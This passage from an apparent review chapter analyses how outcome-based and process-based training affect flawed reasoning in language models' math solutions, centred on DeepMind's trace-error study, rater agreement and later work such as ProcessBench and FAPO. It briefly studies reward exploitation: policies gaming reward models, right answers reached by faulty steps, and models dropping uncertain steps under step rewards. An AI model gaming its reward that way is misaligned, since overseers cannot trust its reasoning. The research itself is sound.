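Since 2024, AI companies have used outcome-based feedback on a much larger scale under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A program checks the model's final answer, or runs tests on its code, and rewards correct results. This is the same basic signal as in Final-Answer RL, but the algorithm usually updates the model continually instead of in a few rounds. Willison (2025) traces the trend to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 and notes that nearly every other major laboratory has followed. He also quotes a review of 2025 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the method the "de facto new major stage" of language-model training.

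*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without first finetuning it on human-written solutions. The model made 16 attempts at each question and earned rewards for reaching a correct result and for following the required format for its reasoning and answer. The rewards did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound. During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was sometimes hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added some supervised finetuning for the full R1 model.

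DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and given them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, judge whether a step was correct, and stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, both process and outcome, because it had seen policies exploit them during long training runs. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a trustworthy answer checker gives no information about individual steps, while a process reward model gives that information but can be wrong.

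These developments support DeepMind's practical conclusion that a model can reach low final-answer error without a written solution to every problem, but they don't show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. DeepSeek did not put the same effort into a process-based alternative to R1-Zero, and it chose answer checks largely because they were more reliable and needed fewer resources. Its researchers also suspected that imitating human solutions limits what a model can discover. If so, outcome-based training might do better than imitation on hard problems, but grade-school arithmetic would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

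The method also needs answers that a program can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that many important tasks, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, have several acceptable answers and no exact check. Even with a check, higher accuracy does not guarantee better reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, models improved about as much when they trained without writing any reasoning.

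## How trace error was defined and measured

Trace error, the study's second measure, is the share of the system's chosen solutions that contain at least one wrong step, counting only solutions that end in the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues estimated it by paying raters to read a sample of those solutions.

### Only correct answers count

The authors left out solutions with wrong answers for a safety reason. They were most interested in errors that remain after a simple check, such as using an answer key to discard solutions that end in the wrong number. The face-mask solution passes that check because its final number is right, although its explanation is bad.

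Trace error is easy to misread because its denominator includes only problems with correct final answers. With majority voting, the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL had a trace error of 19.8%, but it answered 76.5% of the problems correctly. If the solutions that raters read were typical, it gave a right answer with a faulty step on (1 − 0.235) × 19.8% ≈ 15% of all problems. For the SFT model, the share was (1 − 0.223) × 11.4% ≈ 9%. The table divides all the test problems this way, and its last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

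| System, with majority voting | Wrong answer | Right answer, faulty step | Right answer, sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + Final-Answer RL | 23.5% | 15.1% | 61.4% |
| SFT | 22.3% | 8.9% | 68.8% |

Checking final answers requires an answer key, which a pupil asking about a new problem doesn't have. For her, wrong answers matter as much as bad explanations. About 39% of the first model's solutions and 31% of the second's had a wrong answer, a bad explanation, or both.

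Systems also differ in which problems they solve. Suppose one system solves 70 of 100 problems, all with sound steps. Another writes the same 70 solutions and also solves 10 harder problems, three of them with a faulty step. The second system is better, but its trace error is 3.75% and the first system's is zero. This hardly affects a comparison of the two models in the table, which solved about the same number of problems, but it could matter for systems whose final-answer errors are ten points apart.

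### What the raters did

People who applied to check the grade-school math solutions first had to pass a test. They had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four model-generated solutions, and the test included only solutions where three of the authors agreed on the position of that mistake. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed.

Each rater saw the problem, the human-written solution from GSM8K and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. The instructions define this as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that makes the correct solution impossible to reach "without undoing that step". A solution that reaches the right answer will rarely contain a step of the second kind, so trace error depends mostly on whether any step expresses incorrect information.

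For the evaluation, the researchers took 200 solutions with correct answers from each of ten systems and had two raters read each one. The paper's figures imply a total of 2,000 solutions and about 4,000 readings. A solution counted as faulty for a rater if that rater marked any step. Raters also labelled solutions for training the PRM.

The reference solution made the raters' job easier, but it may also have influenced their judgement. When collecting the training labels, the researchers at first asked raters to correct the wrong step. They gave this up after some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the model had started on a different, valid approach. The same reliance on the reference could have led a rater to mark an unfamiliar method as a mistake.

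### How often the raters agreed

On the training solutions, pairs of raters agreed 92% of the time about which step was the first mistake. This figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers had removed 4 of the 21 raters for agreeing too rarely on the same solutions. On the evaluation solutions, raters only had to agree on whether the whole trace was sound, and they did 87% of the time.

The two percentages look similar, but the second is much weaker evidence of reliability. When most solutions are fine, two raters who seldom mark anything will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's κ (kappa) is a statistic that corrects for this:

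κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each marked mistakes at random, at their usual rate. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The researchers report a κ of 0.915 for the training labels and 0.34 for the evaluation. For the evaluation, the formula gives pₑ = (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.80, so raters would have agreed on about 80% of the solutions by chance alone. Their actual agreement, 87%, was only about a third of the way from 80% to 100%. The counts below, for 1,000 solutions, are invented but match the published agreement rate and κ.

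| | Rater B finds a mistake | Rater B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A finds a mistake | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Rater A finds none | 65 | 825 | 890 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The raters in this example agree on 870 solutions, and in 825 of those neither finds a mistake. When one rater finds a mistake, the other finds one in the same solution only 45 times out of 110.

Raters were much less likely to agree by chance on the training labels, because they had to choose one step out of several. By the same formula, chance agreement there was about 6%, although rounding in the published figures means it could be as high as 12%. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference between the two κ values to the kind of solution being labeled. Their training labels came from problems that the SFT model tended to get wrong, and a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear-cut mistake.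 When the answer is right, it can be harder to say whether a step is wrong.

Careful raters can still have a low κ. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes a common criticism that κ treats much of two experts' agreement as luck even when they agree because both correctly recognise that most cases belong to one class. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a model had carried out a step of legal analysis, but a version of κ for several raters was 0.14. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 judgements, close to the DeepMind raters' 87%, and κ was 0.76. Agreement of 89.3% and a κ of 0.76 imply chance agreement of only about 0.55.

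This defence does not help trace error much, because trace error counts the rare class, faulty solutions. If raters agree about sound solutions but not about faulty ones, the error rate remains uncertain, whichever statistic describes their agreement.

### The reported ranges

The DeepMind researchers report a range for each system instead of settling these disagreements by discussion. The low end counts only the solutions that both raters marked as faulty, and the high end counts those that at least one rater marked. The headline figure is the average of the two raters' error rates, which is always the midpoint of the range.

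| System | Both raters | Average | Either rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + Final-Answer RL, majority voting | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| SFT, majority voting | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| SFT + ORM-RL, ORM reranking | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

If all 200 solutions from the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL counted, at least one rater found a mistake in about 63 of them, and both raters did in about 16. The last row shows the lowest trace error in the study, and each mistake counted in it was marked by only one of the two raters.

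The ranges show how much the results depend on the choice of rater. They don't include the chance variation from sampling only 200 solutions, which adds a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points for an error rate near 20% (this figure is also calculated).

### Five solutions that raters marked as faulty

Uesato and colleagues print five randomly selected solutions from the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL. Each has the right final answer but includes a step that a rater marked as incorrect. The solutions vary considerably in how serious their errors are.

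In one problem, Julia's boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away, so she has 80 feet to go and the boat takes on 16 litres. The model calculated the 80 feet correctly, but then wrote that the boat took in 0.2 litres for every 10 feet instead of every foot. The rater marked this step. The model then changed the rate to 0.2 litres per second, multiplied 80 by 0.02, and concluded that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres. Its final answer was still 16, which does not follow from these steps.

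In another, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18 crates, which makes 65, so he misses his target by 55. The model wrongly added his sales to get 55 and subtracted that from 120 to get 65. It then treated this 65 as the number of crates sold instead of the number unsold, subtracted it from 120 again and got 55. The answer was right only because the two mistakes cancelled out. A pupil who used the same method on another problem would get that one wrong.

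A third problem asks how many fish two people caught in total. The model correctly counted 19 for one and 13 for the other and added them to get 32, but it left a blank step before the final answer, and the rater marked that step as an error. The authors note that they would have counted this solution as correct.

The other two are a long, repetitive answer that confuses boys with other children in a classroom, and a solution to a problem about the price of 60 cookies. In the cookie solution, the model gave the calculator 0.1000000000000002 instead of 0.1 but still wrote the correct total of $6. Marking this as an error also seems harsh. Two doubtful marks out of five are too few to correct the headline figure, but wrongly marked errors raise it above the true rate, while errors the raters missed would lower it.

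### What the measure leaves out

A solution with one slip counts the same toward trace error as one that is wrong almost throughout. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined how much such slips matter on far harder questions. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which was written to be difficult for current models. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (15.6%, calculated from their counts) contained an error.

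Yeadon and colleagues then sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two cases. In one of them, the question was whether a resonance frequency would go up or down, but the solution discussed the amplitude instead and reached the right answer by chance. DeepMind has not published a similar breakdown for GSM8K, but its boat and bread-crate solutions belong with the two cases where the argument failed, because their errors are in the main argument.

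The DeepMind definition also depends on what a step states, so it does little to catch omissions. If a model wrote only the correct answer, a rater could find no incorrect statement to mark. Later studies use different rules. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators count skipping essential steps as an error but may ignore small slips that don't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues instead count any false claim and excuse a missing proof. Error rates from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

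A solution can contain only true steps and still avoid the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a problem asking for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tried nearby primes until a set matched. Ren and colleagues call this "solution hacking" because a search replaced the expected number theory. By DeepMind's definition, the solution contains no mistake. Ren and colleagues found such shortcuts in only 0.5% of solutions to easy textbook mathematics, so the definition's failure to count them probably matters little for GSM8K.

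### The same ratio on harder problems

In *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team calculated the share of solutions with correct final answers that contained a wrong step, using four datasets including GSM8K. They sampled solutions from twelve open models and recruited doctoral-level mathematics experts to find the earliest error in each solution, with the reference solution to help them.

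Zheng and colleagues handled disagreement more strictly than DeepMind. Three experts read each solution, and if they differed, a fourth and then a fifth read it until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation.

| Dataset | Solutions with the right answer | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
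| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The GSM8K figure is well below the 11.4% and 19.8% that DeepMind reported with majority voting. The models were different and mostly newer, but how disagreements were handled probably explains part of the gap. Requiring three experts to agree is similar to the rule behind the low end of DeepMind's ranges, which was 4.8% for the SFT model. The GSM8K figure is also based on only seven faulty solutions, which gives a calculated range of about 2% to 7% for the true rate.

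The rise with difficulty is too large to be chance, and the length of the solutions explains only a little of it. The GSM8K solutions had about five steps on average and the OlympiadBench ones about nine. If each step had carried the same risk of error as on GSM8K, only about 6% of the OlympiadBench solutions would have contained an error, but the experts found errors in 32.2%. Errors must therefore be more likely at each step, or less likely to make the final answer wrong. The definition may also account for part of the rise, because the experts counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, and hard problems need more of them.

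The experts also found solutions to harder problems more difficult to judge. On GSM8K, the first three readers agreed on 95.9% of the error-free solutions and 66.7% of those with an error, compared with 80.1% and 47.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, and that discarding solutions could have removed particularly hard problems.

A correct answer is fairly good evidence of correct steps on grade-school problems but weak evidence on Olympiad problems, which Zheng and colleagues see as a limitation of training that rewards only the final answer.

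### Language models as judges

Having experts read solutions is slow and expensive, so many recent studies use a language model instead. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the open model Qwen3-32B to check solutions in which three other models had reached the correct answer, and it marked 20% to 40% of them as flawed. In a test on expert-labeled solutions from *ProcessBench*, Qwen3-32B found 90.8% of the flawed solutions, and 85.1% of the solutions it marked as flawed really were.

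Smaller judges were often too critical. Qwen3-4B-Instruct found 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of its objections were right. Ding and colleagues noticed that such models exaggerate trivial points, such as an unsimplified fraction. The blank step in the fish solution raises the same problem. They also checked some of Qwen3-32B's results by hand. On one competition dataset, it had marked 15.5% of a model's correct-answer solutions as flawed, and people found flaws in 4 out of 20. The figures are compatible, but a sample of 20 is too small to detect anything except a very large error. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) divided the work differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed 680 solutions and drafted a list of typical flaws, and human experts then judged each solution.

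Ren and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models to detect solution hacking and compared its verdicts with those of PhD experts. The panel and the experts agreed on 75.4% of solutions. The panel missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Because misses outnumbered false alarms, Ren and colleagues treat all their reported rates as lower bounds.

That conclusion holds only where hacked solutions are common. With these error rates, the panel would flag about 32% of solutions if 35% were hacked, but about 21% if only 10% were. It would overestimate any share below roughly 30% (all calculations from the published error counts). On easy problems the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions, so its false alarm rate must be far lower there than on hard ones. A judge's accuracy on Olympiad problems is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on GSM8K, and a study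 needs human labels at the level of difficulty it measures.

Newer models vary widely as judges. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight of them to check the 237 physics solutions without seeing the correct answers. DeepSeek-V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of the faulty solutions but passed only 7.8% of the sound ones. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the eight, flagged 72.6% of the faulty solutions and passed 96.1% of the sound ones. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, the judges found the error about half the time on average (calculated from the published breakdown).

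Giving the judges the correct answer did not help with those 24. It raised their detection rate on solutions with wrong answers by 30 percentage points, because they could compare the final answers. On faulty solutions with right answers, the rate fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers then told the judges that wrong answers were correct, the detection rate on those solutions fell by 66 points, although the working had not changed.

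People may also check reasoning less carefully when they see that the answer is right, and DeepMind's raters could see the reference solution for every solution they evaluated. The study did not test whether this made them more lenient. As a precaution, an annotation plan in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) hides the model's answer until annotators have read the reasoning.

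## Which training lowered trace error

Raters found far fewer faulty steps when a model had learned from written solutions. Uesato and colleagues report trace error for ten systems, and the table shows the seven that had no reward model in their training. (The other three used one during reinforcement learning, and the one that started from the few-shot model reached 5.5%.)

| Training | Selection rule | Both raters | Average | Either rater |
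|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + Final-Answer RL | Majority voting | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| SFT + Final-Answer RL | Majority voting | 4.6% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| SFT | Majority voting | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Few-shot + Final-Answer RL | ORM reranking | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| SFT + Final-Answer RL | ORM reranking | 0.5% | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| SFT | ORM reranking | 0.6% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| SFT | PRM reranking | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

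In the main comparison, SFT had a lower trace error than the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL: 11.4% against 19.8% with majority voting, and 4.4% against 12.4% with ORM reranking.

### Whether chance explains the gap

Raters read only 200 solutions from each system, so some of the difference between systems could be due to chance. The size of this effect can be estimated by scoring each solution 0, ½ or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of its two raters marked a mistake. The average score is the reported trace error, and the published ranges give the share of solutions with each score. For the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL and majority voting, the range is 7.9% to 31.7%, so 7.9% of solutions scored 1 and 31.7 − 7.9 = 23.8% scored ½. The gaps and intervals below are calculated from these shares.

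| Selection rule | Mistakes counted | Few-shot + Final-Answer RL | SFT | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Average of raters | 19.8% | 11.4% | 8.4 points | 2.7 to 14.1 |
| Majority voting | Marked by both | 7.9% | 4.8% | 3.1 points | −1.7 to 7.9 |
| ORM reranking | Average of raters | 12.4% | 4.4% | 8.0 points | 4.1 to 11.9 |
| ORM reranking | Marked by both | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.5 points | −0.8 to 3.8 |

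Both gaps in the averaged ratings are larger than sampling error would normally produce. But if we count only the mistakes that both raters marked, there are about 16 faulty solutions against 10 with majority voting and about four against one with ORM reranking, and chance could easily explain differences that small.

The real uncertainty is somewhat greater than these intervals show. At most 21 people rated the solutions, so one unusually strict rater could affect many of them. The intervals also leave out any variation between training runs.

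### Unreliable raters or confusing solutions

Most of the gap comes from solutions that the two raters disagreed on. These solutions account for 5.3 of the 8.4 points with majority voting and 6.5 of the 8.0 points with ORM reranking (calculated from the published ranges).

The gap might therefore reflect the raters more than the models. Random rating mistakes would not be enough to explain it, because they would affect both models' solutions about equally. The raters would have to be harsher on the outcome-trained model, which could happen if the stricter raters read more of its solutions by chance. They could also have reacted to style. The SFT model had learned to write like the reference solutions that the raters saw, but the few-shot model had seen only five such solutions, so even its correct steps may have looked unfamiliar.

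Alternatively, the outcome-trained model's steps may have been harder to follow, even when they were not plainly false. Uesato and colleagues value process-based feedback partly because it selects steps that people understand. If one of two qualified adults thinks a step is wrong, a child may well have trouble with it.

The mistakes that both raters marked fit either explanation. With majority voting, they favour SFT by 1.6 to 1, close to the 1.7 to 1 for the averaged ratings, but there are too few of them to confirm the result. The study gives good evidence that readers had more trouble with the outcome-trained model's solutions, and weaker evidence that those solutions contained more definite errors.

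### Written solutions, reranking and expert labels

Unlike the few-shot model with Final-Answer RL, SFT learned from written solutions and had no reinforcement learning. Combining SFT with Final-Answer RL helps to separate the effects of these two differences. The combined system's trace error was 12.1% with majority voting and 3.7% with ORM reranking, close to SFT alone in both cases. The large drop therefore came with imitation of written solutions, and later training on final answers did not undo it.

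Uesato and colleagues cite a small rise in trace error, from 11.4% to 12.1%, as support for the view that outcome-based training can produce correct answers for incorrect reasons. They note that the rise, equal to one or two solutions in 200, is not statistically significant. With ORM reranking, trace error falls from 4.4% to 3.7%.

Among the systems trained with Final-Answer RL, reranking with an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) lowered trace error about as much as starting from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written solutions. Starting from SFT instead of few-shot prompting lowered it by 7.7 percentage points with majority voting and 8.7 with ORM reranking. Switching from voting to ORM reranking lowered it by 7.4 points for the few-shot version and 8.4 for the SFT version. The improvement from ORM reranking is surprising because the ORM's labels depended only on final answers.

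DeepMind initialized the ORM for the SFT-based systems from the SFT model and the ORM for the few-shot systems from the base model, so some of the advantage of training on written solutions under ORM reranking may come from a better reward model.

The expert labels made little measurable difference. Reranking the supervised fine-tuned model's solutions with the process reward model, which was trained on those labels, instead of the outcome reward model lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions in 200. The calculated 95% interval for the change runs from an increase of about two percentage points to a decrease of about four.

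The comparison does not show that expert labels are useless. DeepMind had only 1,560 labelled solutions and started the PRM from the ORM, so it measured what a small set of labels added to a reward model that already worked well. The labelled solutions also came from problems that the SFT model tended to get wrong, so they may have taught the PRM little about the subtler mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer.

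Grade-school problems may also be too easy to show what expert labels can add. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how well reward models find the earliest wrong step in a solution. One model learned from about 264,000 samples with human step labels, all on competition problems. Another learned from 860,000 samples with automatic labels, which marked a step as correct if a model could reach the right final answer from it. These labels are outcome-based, even though each applies to a single step.

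The model with automatic labels scored higher on GSM8K, 74.0 to 68.2 out of 100, but the model with human labels scored much higher on the Olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, 44.3 to 19.8.

### A summary that does not match the table

One of the DeepMind paper's key findings conflicts with its own results. Uesato and colleagues write that all models using reinforcement learning directly on final answers had high trace error, 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. But SFT followed by Final-Answer RL had a trace error of 12.1% with majority voting and 3.7% with ORM reranking, so the claim is true only of the models that started from the few-shot model. The best process-based result was also lower than stated, since SFT with PRM reranking reached 3.5%.

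The paper's conclusion gives slightly different figures from its results table: 3.4% instead of 3.5% for SFT with PRM reranking, and 12.7% instead of 12.4% for the outcome-based equivalent. Both differences are less than one solution in 200, too small to affect the comparison.

### Flawed reasoning during training on answers

DeepMind did not report trace error for the few-shot model before Final-Answer RL, so the study cannot show whether that training made the model's reasoning better or worse. The closest available figure is 14.0%, which other researchers reported for PaLM, a much larger model prompted with worked examples. Uesato and colleagues mention that solutions from early rounds had many faulty steps, which suggests the few-shot model's trace error started high.

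Ding and colleagues tracked this over time as they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct final answers. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to look for flaws in the solutions that reached correct answers. Accuracy rose steadily during training, but the share of these solutions with flaws stayed near 30%. This figure is not directly comparable with DeepMind's 19.8% because the judge was different and the problems were harder, and Zheng and colleagues found that harder problems make flawed reasoning more common.

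Ding and colleagues had reason to expect a model to write fewer flawed solutions as it improved. When they grouped problems by how often a model solved them, flawed solutions were most common on the problems it rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. They suspected that the reward was preventing this decline, because a flawed solution with the right answer received the same reward as a sound one. In a trial run, they penalised flawed solutions as heavily as wrong answers. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems improved more slowly at first but ended higher.

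The final method, FAPO, gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same problem, which equals the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. Training therefore reinforces flawed solutions with right answers while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, because a reward of 0 is then above average, and discourages them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

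With a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO reduced the flawed share on AIME 2024 from 15.5% to 7.1%, as judged by Qwen3-32B, and raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.4%. The flawed share fell less on GPQA-Diamond, from 45.7% to 42.0%. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, whose answers a model can sometimes guess.

Rewarding individual steps can also have bad effects. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps before the first error, the model began to leave out uncertain steps, and its progress stalled.

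In the GSM8K experiment by Palandye and colleagues, the model trained with step rewards was the most accurate, but only 22% of its solutions to 45 test problems had well-formed reasoning, compared with 40% for the model trained with answer rewards. This is weak evidence, since it compares about 10 solutions with 18. Their abstract describes the opposite result. The step rewards checked only numbers, so a model could earn them with a long and contradictory explanation. A reward with 90% of its weight on the steps and 10% on the answer produced the highest share of well-formed reasoning, 60%.

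### When rewards for answers favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding final answers does improve reasoning. Their proof concerns GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1. For a single problem, let

- p be the share of the model's solutions with sound reasoning,
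- α be the probability that a sound solution reaches the right answer, and
- β be the probability that an unsound solution does.

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. GRPO calculates an "advantage" for each solution, which is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With enough samples, the expected advantages are

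sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ.

If α > β, training favours sound solutions on average, even though nobody checks the steps.

The filter in Final-Answer RL, which keeps only solutions that reach the right answer, can raise the share of sound solutions in the same way. As an invented example, suppose that half of a model's solutions are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. Of every 100 solutions, the filter keeps 45 sound ones and 15 unsound ones, so the sound share rises from 50% to 75%.

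We can reasonably assume that α > β overall, but β differs between kinds of unsound reasoning. A wrong calculation usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers discourages it. The statement "there are 2 days in a day" in the face-mask solution did not affect the answer. For mistakes like that, β is about equal to α, and the reward does almost nothing to remove them. Trace error counts only mistakes in solutions that still reached the right answer, so it mostly counts the kind that answer rewards are worst at removing.

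Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) adds a proof that training on answers can fail to teach even very simple combinations of steps when the base model is poor, because correct intermediate steps then lead to right answers too rarely.

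To test their theory, Wen and colleagues modified a common measure called Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the written steps.) If a model writes G solutions to a problem and D of them meet both conditions, then

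CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K solutions from n. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of K solutions includes none of the D good ones.

By Pass@K, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with and then overtook DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on answer rewards, as K increased. Some researchers had taken this pattern to mean that the training only makes existing solutions more frequent. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

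CoT-Pass@K can rise because a model solves more problems, even if the same share of its correct solutions is flawed. Wen and colleagues also report a measure closer to DeepMind's, the share of right-answer solutions with sound reasoning, which is one minus trace error. In their own training run, this share rose from the earliest steps onward. But after 180 steps, when the model got nearly all the easier training problems right, a substantial fraction of its solutions to them still had flawed reasoning. On the harder problems, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound reasoning.

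Wen and colleagues saw a slow improvement, while Ding and colleagues saw almost none. The two groups' models and judges differed in size. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, ran it several times on each solution, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but both groups still found many flawed solutions late in training.

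In a smaller experiment on GSM8K, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (*Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, 2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on answer rewards and had GPT-4o look for errors in solutions with right answers. On problems the model could already solve, the share with an error-free solution rose to as much as 96%. On newly solved problems, the share was about 85% after training; it was 0% before training by definition, because the untrained model had no right answers there. These percentages are very uncertain because GPT-4o classified only 57.8% of a human-labelled test set correctly.

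Reasoning can improve on average without improving on every problem. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind correct answers on problems of different difficulty. On hard problems that the model being trained failed to learn, this reasoning was poor throughout training.

### Imitation before rewards for answers

The DeepMind results suggest that a model can keep good reasoning habits through training on answers if it first imitates good solutions. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found a similar pattern on a set of puzzles and mathematical tasks, using two other measures:

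- **Causal importance of reasoning (CIR)** shows whether the model's answer depends on its written steps. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each point and compared the probability of the final answer there with its probability after the full reasoning. A CIR near zero means that the steps made almost no difference.
- **Sufficiency of reasoning (SR)** shows whether the steps are clear enough to lead someone else to the answer. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the two results agree.

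When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 tasks with rewards for right answers, CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. In an extreme case, another model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its prompt, as its reasoning for a number puzzle.

The researchers then took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before repeating the reinforcement learning, they finetuned the model on a few examples of step-by-step reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the separate final answer. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

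| Examples imitated first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. The researchers also raised CIR and SR without examples by adding either measure to the reward.

DeepMind trained its SFT model on 7,118 written solutions, so the success of 64 examples here suggests that a much smaller set might sometimes be enough. But neither CIR nor SR measures whether the steps are true. The face-mask solution would probably score well on SR, because its calculations lead to 12 even though what it says about days makes no sense.

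Mathematics may also be less prone to this decline than the puzzles. When the researchers trained on the hardest level of the MATH dataset without prior imitation, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. They suggest that reasoning improves when a model cannot learn a task without it.

Imitation also has limits. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on iGSM, a collection of artificial grade-school math problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities the solution needs, so the researchers could check every step automatically instead of relying on raters.

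One model learned only from valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, right answers nearly always came with valid steps. On problems with 23 operations, the model got 58.0% of the answers right, but 31.6% of the solutions with right answers had an invalid step. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. It is easier to get the right answer by luck in iGSM than in GSM8K, because every iGSM answer is a whole number from 0 to 22 and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

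The quality of the training solutions also matters. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions copied from unrelated problems, it still answered 82% of problems of lengths seen in training correctly, but none of its written solutions was valid. DeepMind's SFT model learned from careful human solutions, and the raters judged it only on GSM8K problems, the same kind it had trained on.

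## What reward models learned from answers and from expert labels

Reranking with the ORM reduced the faulty steps in solutions with correct answers, even though its training labels came only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions for individual steps matched human experts' labels more often than they matched the answer-based labels it was trained on, which probably explains the reduction.

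### Two labels for the same solution

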